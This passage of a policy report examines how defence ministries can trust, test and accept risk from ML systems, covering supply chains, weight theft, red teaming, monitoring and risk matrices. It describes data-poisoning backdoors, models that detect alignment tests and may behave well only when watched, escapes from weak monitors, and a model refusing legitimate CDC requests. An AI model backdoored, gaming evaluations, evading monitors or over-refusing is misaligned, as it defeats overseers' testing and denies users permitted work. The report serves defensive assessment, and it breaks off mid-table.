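| Non-ML fallback | Analysts watch the most important sites | Keyword search | Staff, practice and speed |
| Least privilege and separation of untrusted text | Stops a label from triggering an action by itself | Prevents most leaks, but not false answers | Some tasks become impossible |
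| Human checking | Catches false boxes, and missed vehicles only through sampling | Catches harmful actions if requests are few | Analysts' time |

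## How far can outside suppliers of models and data be trusted?

A defence ministry can sign its own training data and restrict its assistant's permissions, but it seldom trains the underlying model. Training one of the most advanced language models costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and most of the people who know how to do it work for a few companies. In 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of these companies, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). In May 2026 the department agreed with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks. An image model like the drone's is much cheaper to train, but its developers still usually start from a downloaded model.

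The buyer of a closed commercial model normally can't see its training data, the details of its training or which employees could have tampered with either. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the file containing its weights, but nobody can tell from those billions of numbers what the model has been trained to do, and the developer may still keep the training data secret. In both cases, users have to rely heavily on what the supplier tells them and on tests of how the model behaves.

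### From training data to updates

The contractor that builds the drone's model might buy aerial photographs from one company and pay another to label them. A dishonest employee at either company could poison the data. The contractor also downloads a base model that outsiders trained on pictures nobody in the project has seen, and a backdoor in that model may survive further training. The contractor then fine-tunes the model on the labelled photographs, often on rented computers, where an intruder could copy secret pictures or replace the finished weights.

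Attackers can also get in through the software that loads a model. Some common model file formats can hold executable code as well as weights, so opening a downloaded model can install malware. Code libraries can carry malware too. In 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a library for detecting objects in images, and people who installed it also installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner. A drone developer could easily use such a library, and a spy would have installed something harder to notice.

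For the document assistant, hosting matters more. If a cloud company runs the model, its administrators and subcontractors may be able to read the officers' questions, and a break-in at the company could expose those questions.

Updates are risky because a new version may behave differently from the one the ministry tested. Updating a language model means training a new one, so much of the earlier testing no longer applies. A supplier may change a hosted model at any time unless the contract forbids it, but a copy on the ministry's own computers stays the same until someone replaces it.

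### The Australian-led guidance and bills of materials

Australia published guidance on these risks in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The guidance advises organisations to identify every supplier and subcontractor, and to settle responsibilities in the contract. The contract might give the buyer a right to audit the supplier, forbid the supplier from training on the buyer's data, and specify how the service would continue in an emergency.

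The technical advice is to choose file formats that cannot run code, keep a register of approved model versions and test each new version before using it. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Commonwealth of Australia, 2026), the revision added sections on updating risk management, holding outside data on isolated systems until someone has tested it, and checking that models perform as expected. Most of this is sound practice for any software. It is harder to know how much a supplier will disclose, and the guidance tells buyers to demand an AI bill of materials.

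An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model. It can include the base model and its version, the datasets and their sources, the software libraries and any known limitations. If researchers found a backdoor in a public image model, a ministry with good records could learn within minutes which of its systems were built on that model, instead of having to write to every contractor and wait for replies.

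However, the list reveals little about the quality of each ingredient. It may show which firm labelled the photographs, but not that one of its employees mislabelled some. For a language model, the entry for training data may be as vague as "public web text". The supplier writes the list itself, and the buyer can rarely check it by rebuilding the model, because the buyer would have to pay for the training again.

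A bill of materials also needs protection. An enemy who obtained it could learn which public model the drone's developers started from and use that model to prepare a transfer attack.

### Theft from the supplier

Encrypting the weights on the drone achieves little if an enemy can copy them from the contractor's office. An intelligence service that stole a language model could practise prompt injections on it without limit and retrain it to remove its safeguards. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the US Department of Defense's chief technology officer, has said he is concerned about companies releasing "cyber weapons" and gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example. Anyone who stole the weights of such a model could bypass the company's controls on who may use it.

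In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a company's model weights. They proposed five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
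| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading intelligence service in its routine work | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The same service pursuing a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Companies can make a lot of progress with familiar methods, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and watching for disloyal staff. SL5 requires much more. Researchers would have to train and study models on completely isolated networks, and customers' questions would go to special hardware that runs the model but never releases the weights. The study concluded that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

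Another SL5 measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the building. If the weights take up *W* bytes and the connection carries *b* bytes a second, copying them takes at least

$$t = \frac{W}{b}$$

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes. A thief could copy it in 13 minutes over a connection of 1,250 megabytes a second, but would need more than 11 days if the supplier limited the connection to one megabyte a second. The limit can't be lower than customers need, though. If 10,000 people are using the model at once and each receives about 400 bytes of text a second, the connection must carry four megabytes a second. A thief who could disguise the weights as a tenth of that traffic would finish in 29 days.

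This protection is therefore harder to use for a company with many millions of customers than for a military network with a few thousand users. The department can insist on a separate, isolated copy for its own work, but an enemy could instead steal the original, which the company's researchers still need every day.

### Chinese open-weight models

Some of the best downloadable models are Chinese, and American companies use them because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called this a security risk. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairmen warned that removing the models later would take years. They want the government to bar the models from federal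 contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models.

The main counter-argument is that open weights give the user more control than a hosted service does. The user can run the model on a computer with no outside connection, so it can't send anything to China, and the publisher can't change or withdraw it. Researchers can also study its internal calculations and search for backdoors for as long as they like, which they can't do with a closed model they can access only over the internet.

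This argument is convincing about spying but weaker about sabotage. Searchers may miss a backdoor if they don't know its trigger, and isolation doesn't stop a model from giving a wrong answer about a bridge. Writing software is the most worrying use, because the code leaves the isolated computer and may run in a weapon or on a network. A model with a backdoor could add a subtle flaw only when the request mentions a particular military system.

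American models could contain backdoors too, but Chinese companies are more exposed to pressure from a government that the US military may have to fight. The department already has agreements with eight American suppliers, so it would lose little by keeping Chinese models out of its own systems. A ban would be more expensive for small contractors, which may have built products on these models without the department's knowledge. Bills of materials would help the department find those products.

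An allied ministry has a harder choice, because an American supplier's models can also become unavailable. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and that Indian developers lost access overnight. A model they had downloaded would have kept working, whether or not it was Chinese.

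### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also restrict what customers do with a model. The US Department of Defense has lost one of its main AI suppliers in a dispute over such limits. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the department had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

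On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The government usually gives this label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Hegseth issued the formal designations under two laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

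The department mainly objected to a private company having a veto over lawful military operations. Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said that Anthropic had suggested the department call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the people who wrote existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier. In court, it argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety.

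In the California case, Anthropic gave uncontradicted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude on the department's systems, or see what users ask it. The usage limits exist only in the contract, and no software enforces them. The department and its cloud providers test each new version themselves before approving it. By the end of the case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued only that it could not trust the company.

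On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She struck down the government-wide ban, an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company, and one of the two designations. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable given Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her reading, the law's history concerns hostile states, and it is aimed at sabotage and similar manipulation, not at a contractor openly enforcing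 its own terms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. For now, only one of the two designations stands.

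The appeals judges were right that a model can behave unexpectedly. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A model's training can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But these are reasons to test any model before relying on it, and they don't distinguish Anthropic from the companies that replaced it.

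The department's concern is more persuasive for future versions of a model. A supplier that can't alter a delivered model still decides how to train the next one and whether to sell it, and in a fast-moving field a model that never changes soon becomes outdated. A presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that forces depend on. The memo protects the current version but doesn't oblige anyone to build a suitable successor.

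Changing suppliers took the department about half a year. On March 5 it gave its organisations 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. In September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified AI work had moved and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. A ministry that keeps a second supplier's model tested and ready could switch faster, but it would have to pay for two sets of tests, and the second model would probably be open to prompt injection too.

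### Reporting duties and outside audits

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a law that would make the largest suppliers disclose more. Vincent reports that it would apply to companies with AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more. They would have to describe their security measures, list who has access to their weights, and disclose any cases of a model evading safeguards or taking unprompted actions. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, such as a theft of weights, and seven days to report a flaw or worrying behaviour after finding it material.

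The bill would give the department information that it now gets only if a supplier volunteers it or a contract requires it. But the seven days start only once someone has found a problem to be material, which gives a company a reason to decide slowly. The $100 million threshold would also leave out most data-labelling firms and small software makers, although a poisoned photograph or library could come from either. Congress has separately ordered security requirements for AI contractors in Section 1513 of its defence act for 2026. The Banks–Gillibrand bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

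Outside audits will probably start sooner. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, consists of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, so companies may choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the audits must cover.

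A competent auditor could check who can copy the weights and whether an alarm would sound if someone tried. That would be useful evidence for a ministry, which can't easily inspect a supplier's offices itself. But the auditor could not certify that a model has no backdoor, and the companies choose and presumably pay their auditors. The six companies also don't include four of the eight that agreed in May to put AI on the department's classified networks: Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection.

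## What can testing and monitoring prove?

A ministry that can't see how a supplier trained a model has to judge the model largely by its behaviour. Testing gives a good estimate of how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use, but it is a much poorer guide to what happens when an enemy looks for those mistakes.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose testers fly the drone past 300 launchers and its model finds every one. The true miss rate *p* could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

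$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. For 300 clean trials the bound is 1%, so the testers can state with 95% confidence only that the model misses fewer than one launcher in 100. A single miss would raise the bound to about 1.6%. To claim fewer than one miss in 10,000 at the same confidence, they would need about 30,000 clean trials. Running that many trials is easy for a language model answering typed questions but close to impossible for a drone.

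The trials also have to be separate. Successive video frames of one launcher are so alike that they amount to little more than one trial. Separate flights can overlap too. If the testers make *m* flights past each launcher, the number of independent trials is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is 0 if results for the same launcher are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. With ρ = 0.5, thirty flights past each of ten launchers are equivalent to only about 19 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 15%.

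### Measuring the cost of an attack

The bound holds only if real use resembles the test, and an enemy will make sure it doesn't. Suppose that one paint scheme in 10,000 fools the drone's model. Testers who try 300 random schemes have a 97% chance of seeing no failures, and they will correctly report that random schemes seldom fool the model. An enemy who finds one that does will paint it on every launcher, and the model will then miss nearly all of them. The failure rate under attack depends on how hard the enemy searches, which random trials cannot measure.

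A red team, which attacks the system as an enemy would, can measure the resources an attack needs. For example, it might find that four people with a public base model, three weeks and $50,000 could hide a launcher from the drone at 1,000 metres. The ministry can compare this with its enemies' resources and what they would gain. If each attempt costs *c* and works with probability *p*, the expected cost of one success is *c*/*p*. A defence that cuts the success rate of a $10,000 attempt from one in two to one in fifty therefore raises the enemy's expected cost from $20,000 to $500,000. That would put off most criminals, but probably not an army trying to protect a launcher worth several million dollars.

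When a red team succeeds, the ministry knows that a capable enemy would need no more effort than the team did, and perhaps much less. If the team fails, the ministry learns only that these people did not find a way in with the time and access they had. The team must know the defences and adapt its attacks to them, since Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested only after tailoring attacks to each one.

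### How the Pentagon's red teams work

The US Department of Defense tests the cybersecurity of a new system in set phases, ending with a simulated enemy attack. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages DARPA's SABER programme on battlefield attacks, stated in a briefing for interested companies that nothing equivalent existed for AI (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2025). The department had no guidelines for certifying AI red teams, no test ground for them and no adequate tools. He wants SABER to provide a model that other test organisations can copy.

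DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes two exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make rotary-wing drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise takes nine months and includes four week-long experiments. The red team uses only existing methods in the first experiment, which sets a baseline, and brings newly developed tools to the other three.

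The red team starts without passwords, planted backdoors or the model's weights, so it has to steal whatever it needs. It can combine printed patterns, hacking and electronic interference. For example, it might break into the store of training data and poison the model so that it works on the test range but fails in a particular environment. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and had neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. But SABER also restricts its red team, which may corrupt the model so that the vehicle steers badly but may not hack the steering directly, even though a real enemy would.

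DARPA scores the red team with a single number:

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

*P* is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled from 0 to 1, and the three weights θ add up to 1. Suppose an attack halves the vehicle's speed (*P* = 0.5), with *T* = 0.6 and *C* = 0.4. If the weights are equal, the score is 2. DARPA wants each exercise to end with a score 40% above its baseline, so if the baseline is 2, the target is 2.8.

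This score can be misleading. With equal weights, an instant, free attack that does no harm scores 3, while one that stops the vehicle completely at the maximum time and cost scores only 1.5. DARPA intends the score to show a range of trade-offs and plans to adjust the weights for each exercise, but anyone deciding whether to field the vehicle should look at *P*, *T* and *C* separately. Bastian's briefing calls the inverse of the score a "proxy measure for operational security risk", but the inverse rises as attacks become slower, costlier and less harmful, so a high value means a safer system.

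DARPA has published no results from SABER. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May, so some of the work will probably continue into 2028.

SABER leaves out language models, but the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has run exercises on them. In a pilot it announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts used three language models to summarise medical notes and answer medical questions. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. Exercises like this are good at finding mistakes ordinary users will run into, but clinicians are unlikely to think of everything a foreign intelligence service would try. The number of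 problems reported also depends heavily on how many people take part and how long they spend.

### Models that suspect a test

Language models can also recognise that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance by giving it a chance to misuse somebody's password.

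Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, but in 960 of them its written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. If it behaves well only when it detects a possible test, those 960 runs are no evidence of how it will behave in real use. The other 40 runs give an upper bound of 3/40, or 7.5%, on its rate of bad behaviour, instead of the 0.3% calculated from all 1,000. Even 7.5% may be too low, because a model can detect a test without writing this down, and AISI found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

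In the worst case, a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. But a model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and even one that suspects a test may behave exactly as it would at work. Testers can also make the test harder to recognise by replaying real office tasks with real files. They still can't easily tell a model that always behaves well from one that does so only when observed, so good test results are a weak reason to give an assistant more access.

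### Assurance cases

No single test can show whether a system is secure enough, so engineers combine their evidence in an assurance case. This is a structured document that sets out a claim about the system, the reasoning behind it, the evidence for each step of that reasoning and the doubts that remain. The method comes from safety engineering, where engineers use it for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

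The main claim for the drone might be that it and its analysts find at least 95% of undisguised launchers in daylight, over farmland and within a tested range of heights, and that fooling them with a disguise is at least as hard for an enemy as fooling a person watching the video. The developers could support this claim with four smaller ones.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
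| The model finds undisguised launchers | The test flights resemble real missions | 300 separate encounters without a miss | The enemy may have launchers that nobody has photographed |
| Fooling the model costs at least as much as fooling a person | A red team that had the weights found no cheaper way | Six weeks of attacks in the field | A better team might find one |
| The model has no backdoor | The developers can trace every picture and have searched for triggers | Signed records and search results | Outsiders trained the public base model |
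| The unit will notice if the model starts to fail | The radar and the random video checks don't depend on the model | Drills with hidden launchers | Busy analysts may skip the checks |

The last column is probably the most useful, because it shows the person who has to approve the drone what they would be accepting. It also discourages overconfidence. If the main claim depends on all four smaller claims and reviewers are 95% sure of each, they should be only about 81% sure of the main claim (0.95⁴), assuming the doubts are unrelated.

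An assurance case can become paperwork for a decision that everyone has already made. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. Most people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Reviewers from outside the project might have been quicker to question that assumption, especially if their job was to find gaps.

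### Watching a system in service

The evidence from daylight flights over farmland is much less useful when snow falls, the enemy buys a new launcher or a mechanic fits a different camera. Engineers call such changes drift. The drone's software can check some limits itself, such as height and brightness. For subtler changes, the unit can track how many boxes the model draws, how high its confidence scores are and how many boxes the analysts reject.

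Suppose analysts normally reject 5% of the boxes. In a random sample of 400, they would reject about 20, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4. If the unit investigates whenever they reject 34 or more, it will seldom have a false alarm. A change in the rate of missed launchers is much harder to detect because there are so few launchers. If the drone passes over ten a month and its miss rate rises from 10% to 30%, it will miss three on average instead of one. But three or more misses would also occur by chance in 7% of normal months, so the unit might need several months to be sure that the miss rate had risen. It could find out faster by parking launchers of its own along the route, since it would know where they were.

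An attack often affects one type of object or one user while everything else works normally. The radar may keep finding one type of vehicle that the camera's model misses. The document assistant may try to use a tool that has nothing to do with the officer's question, or start behaving oddly for several officers after someone adds a file to the library. To investigate, security staff need logs of the model version, the inputs and every use of a tool. The assistant's logs will contain secret questions and passages, so they need as much protection as the library. Logs of actions alone may not be enough, because when AISI told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, a monitor that checked only their actions caught recent models less often than earlier ones.

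If a new version causes problems, the quickest remedy is usually to roll back to the last approved version. The unit needs a signed copy of that version and some practice at switching. For a hosted model, it also needs a contract that obliges the supplier to keep the old version running. A rollback restores any weaknesses that the new version had fixed, and it won't remove a backdoor if both versions were trained on the same poisoned data. In that case, the unit has to switch to its non-ML fallback.

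Some changes should reopen the approval. New weights, a different sensor, a new region and wider permissions all undermine part of the original evidence. The loss of a drone with its weights on board also undermines it, as does a red team's discovery of an attack that needs far fewer resources. An assurance case lets reviewers see which claims depend on what changed and retest only those. They should agree on the triggers before the system enters service, because once a unit depends on the drone, its commanders have a strong reason to call every change minor.

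### A proposed programme for reporting incidents

An odd result in one unit may be the first sign of an attack on many, but people can recognise it only if somebody collects the reports. In May 2026 a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a single reporting programme across the Department of Defense in *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would cover any AI system that causes unintended harm, goes outside its approved limits or performs much worse than it should in realistic conditions, as well as near misses and exploitable weaknesses.

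An official would sort the reports by whether they need a response locally, from one programme or from the whole department. For the most serious group, the department would have to write a plan to correct the problem and confirm that any fixes were in place before continuing to use the system. The proposal would protect anyone who reports in good faith, including subcontractors' employees, so it could reach the data-labelling firms that the Banks–Gillibrand bill would mostly leave out. Its main weaknesses are that it requires only "prompt" reporting, with no fixed deadline, and that nobody can report an attack they haven't noticed.

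The programme had not become law by December 8, 2026, the date on the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the whole defence act, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Both chambers still had to pass the act.

### Testing a new model in 30 days

Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the department aims to give its users the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The House subcommittee's proposal would write the same target into law for the department's shared AI platforms, such as GenAI.mil. It would also require the department to build up its ability to test these systems, including through simulated attacks and supplier checks.

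Thirty days is plenty for automated tests. If each question takes ten seconds and 100 copies of the model run at once, 30,000 questions take 50 minutes, and software can replay every attack that worked on earlier models. Human red teams are slower because they have to learn how the new model behaves, try attacks, and adapt when they fail. If installation takes ten days and fixing and retesting take another ten, the red team has only ten days left. A SABER exercise takes nine months, so if a supplier released a new model every two months, four newer models would be out before the exercise finished.

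The drone would be even harder to test on this timetable. If testers can manage ten separate encounters with launchers in a day, they need 30 days of good weather to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%. Testing whether an adversary can fool the model would take more time. Fortunately, the proposed objective applies to shared platforms, not to weapons or sensors.

For the document assistant, the department can avoid much of the conflict by relying on protections that stay the same when the model changes. Testers could spend months attacking the assistant's permissions, the software that opens its files and the rules that block outgoing messages. They would still need to check how each new model works with these protections, but wouldn't have to start again. The new model could begin with a few hundred users, unclassified manuals and no tools, and get more access as evidence builds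 up. If the department relied mainly on each model's own resistance to prompt injection, it would have to repeat the slowest tests for every release, and 30 days would be too short.

### Fewer independent testers

The department has also cut its main independent test office. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of weapons, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. The armed services still run their own operational tests, but fewer people outside the services now check them.

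The cuts' effect on AI testing is hard to measure because there seems to be no public count of tests that the department has delayed or dropped. According to SIGNAL Media, the office is one of SABER's partners and so could help turn the programme's methods into routine tests, but it now has far fewer people to do so.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office can't easily fill the gap. GAO found in October 2026 that the AI office had workforce problems of its own and recommended that it address them. Officials told the auditors that the division responsible for AI testing and monitoring was also meant to speed up adoption and reduce policy barriers, so its staff may be reluctant to recommend a delay. The U.S. House of Representatives text of December 8 includes a section on deputy directors for the independent test office and the availability of its annual reports. More deputies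 could help the test office set priorities but would not replace the testers and analysts it has lost.

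## What makes the remaining risk acceptable, and who may accept it?

Testing cannot show that the drone or the document assistant has no weaknesses left, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to accept. Officials can compare the risk with a fixed limit, ask whether reducing it further would cost far too much, or weigh it against the system's benefits. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same system.

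### A fixed limit

The UK Government's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021) defines risk appetite as the level of risk at which an organisation aims to operate, and risk tolerance as the level at which it is willing to operate. People often use the terms interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because a system whose risk falls between the two levels can stay in service while its owners improve it.

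For the drone, a ministry might set an appetite of missing 5% of undisguised launchers and a tolerance of 10%. If the model misses 7 of 100 in tests, its measured miss rate is within tolerance, but its true rate could be as high as about 13%, so a cautious official would ask for more test flights.

A limit on the assistant's wrong answers about bridges, such as one in 1,000, would work in the same way. A limit on leaks is harder to set. Nobody can promise zero leaks from a language model that reads outside files, so a ministry that required zero for its war plans would have to keep them away from the assistant. It could instead set a minimum for what a leak would cost an enemy, for example by rejecting any design that a red team can break for less than $1 million. *Measuring Security*, a discussion card made with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, says that how much security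 is enough for military AI depends on the use, the consequences of failure and the adversary, but it gives no number.

Fixed limits are easy to check and hard to dispute, but they ignore the cost of improving the system and what would happen without it. For example, a drone that misses 9% of launchers passes even if a cheap software change would cut this to 6%, while one that misses 11% fails even if analysts would miss most launchers without the drone.

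### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and held that the owner could leave out a precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

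Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a precaution only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, as the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the employer must adopt the precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. In symbols, the employer may leave it out only if

$$\frac{C}{B} > k$$

where *C* is the cost of the precaution, *B* is the value of the harm it would prevent, and *k* is the ratio that counts as gross. The courts have never set a value for *k*. HSE reports rules of thumb from its nuclear inspectors, who start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

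Suppose that adding radar to a squadron's drones costs £2 million a year and prevents expected harm to troops valued at £1 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the radar, but the cost is only twice the benefit, so under the rule of thumb for workers the ministry should buy it. If the enemy attacks half as often as the ministry assumed, the benefit falls to £500,000 and the cost is four times the benefit, which may be enough to justify rejecting the radar. HSE advises organisations to test their assumptions in this way, especially when they use the figures to reject a precaution. Nobody knows how often an enemy will attack, so whoever chooses that figure can largely determine whether the radar appears justified.

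For the assistant, the ministry might require an officer to approve every outgoing message. If 200 officers each spend an hour a week on this, at £40 an hour for 46 weeks a year, the rule costs £368,000 a year. If it removes a 2% annual chance of a leak that would do £10 million of harm, the benefit is £200,000 a year. The cost is 1.84 times the benefit, so the ministry should adopt the rule. The legal duty strictly covers only health, safety and welfare, so it could apply to a leaked arrival date that might get soldiers killed, but not to a leaked budget. A ministry can still apply the same reasoning to secrets whose leak would endanger nobody.

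Most ALARP decisions rest on established good practice, but ML security has little of it. HSE expects organisations with a new technology to follow whatever good practice exists, then compare the remaining risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it further. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) takes a broad view of this sacrifice, which in its *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy (JSP 376)* (2024) can include the time a control takes to introduce and its effect on operations. This is sensible, but it also allows a project short of time to use its deadline as a reason to leave out a control.

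A risk can remain high after an organisation has taken every practicable precaution. The MOD therefore also asks whether the risk is tolerable, which depends partly on whether wider society would accept it.

### Weighing risk against benefit

Soldiers and rescuers take risks that no factory would allow. The Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a fireman injured by a heavy jack on a lorry unsuited to carrying it (BAILII, 1954). The crew had been hurrying to free a trapped woman, and the court held that the fire service "must always involve risk".

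The MOD's *JSP 815 Volume 2 Element 4* (2023) uses similar reasoning. Leaders may take a tolerable risk if the benefit is greater than the most reasonably foreseeable harm. They may take an otherwise unacceptable risk only in exceptional circumstances, such as actual or imminent combat or saving a life.

If analysts can watch only a tenth of the drone's video, they will find about 5 of 50 launchers without the model. If the enemy disguises 20 launchers with paint and the model finds all the others, the unit still finds 30. The model is therefore still useful after quite a successful attack. The case for using it is much weaker if the enemy can make it label buses as troop carriers, because finding more launchers does not reduce the danger to the passengers.

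Officials should weigh each of the assistant's permissions separately. Access to manuals might save staff 500 hours a month and expose nothing secret. Adding access to movement orders might save another 50 hours but expose every brigade's route. If officials judged the two permissions together, the assistant could look worthwhile because the first is so useful, even though the second is not worth the risk.

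Comparing risk with benefit is weak on its own because enthusiasts can easily exaggerate the benefit, and a very useful system can pass without cheap improvements that would reduce its risk. The three tests work better together. A fixed limit rules out the worst systems, ALARP requires affordable improvements, and the comparison with benefit determines whether to use the system at all.

### The US risk matrix

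The US Department of Defense (DoD) classifies each safety risk by severity and probability, and sends the more serious ones to more senior officials. Its system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012. The current revision is Change 1 of September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). In a 2024 briefing, DeLuca described a working group that would recommend whether to revise the standard or replace some or all of it with a non-government one.

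DoD's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate official is willing to accept without further mitigation. This settles who decides, but gives that person no test to apply. The standard has four severity classes:

- **Catastrophic:** a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- **Critical:** permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
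- **Marginal:** an injury that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- **Negligible:** anything less.

Assessors combine a hazard's severity with one of five probability levels to find the risk level. A sixth probability level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
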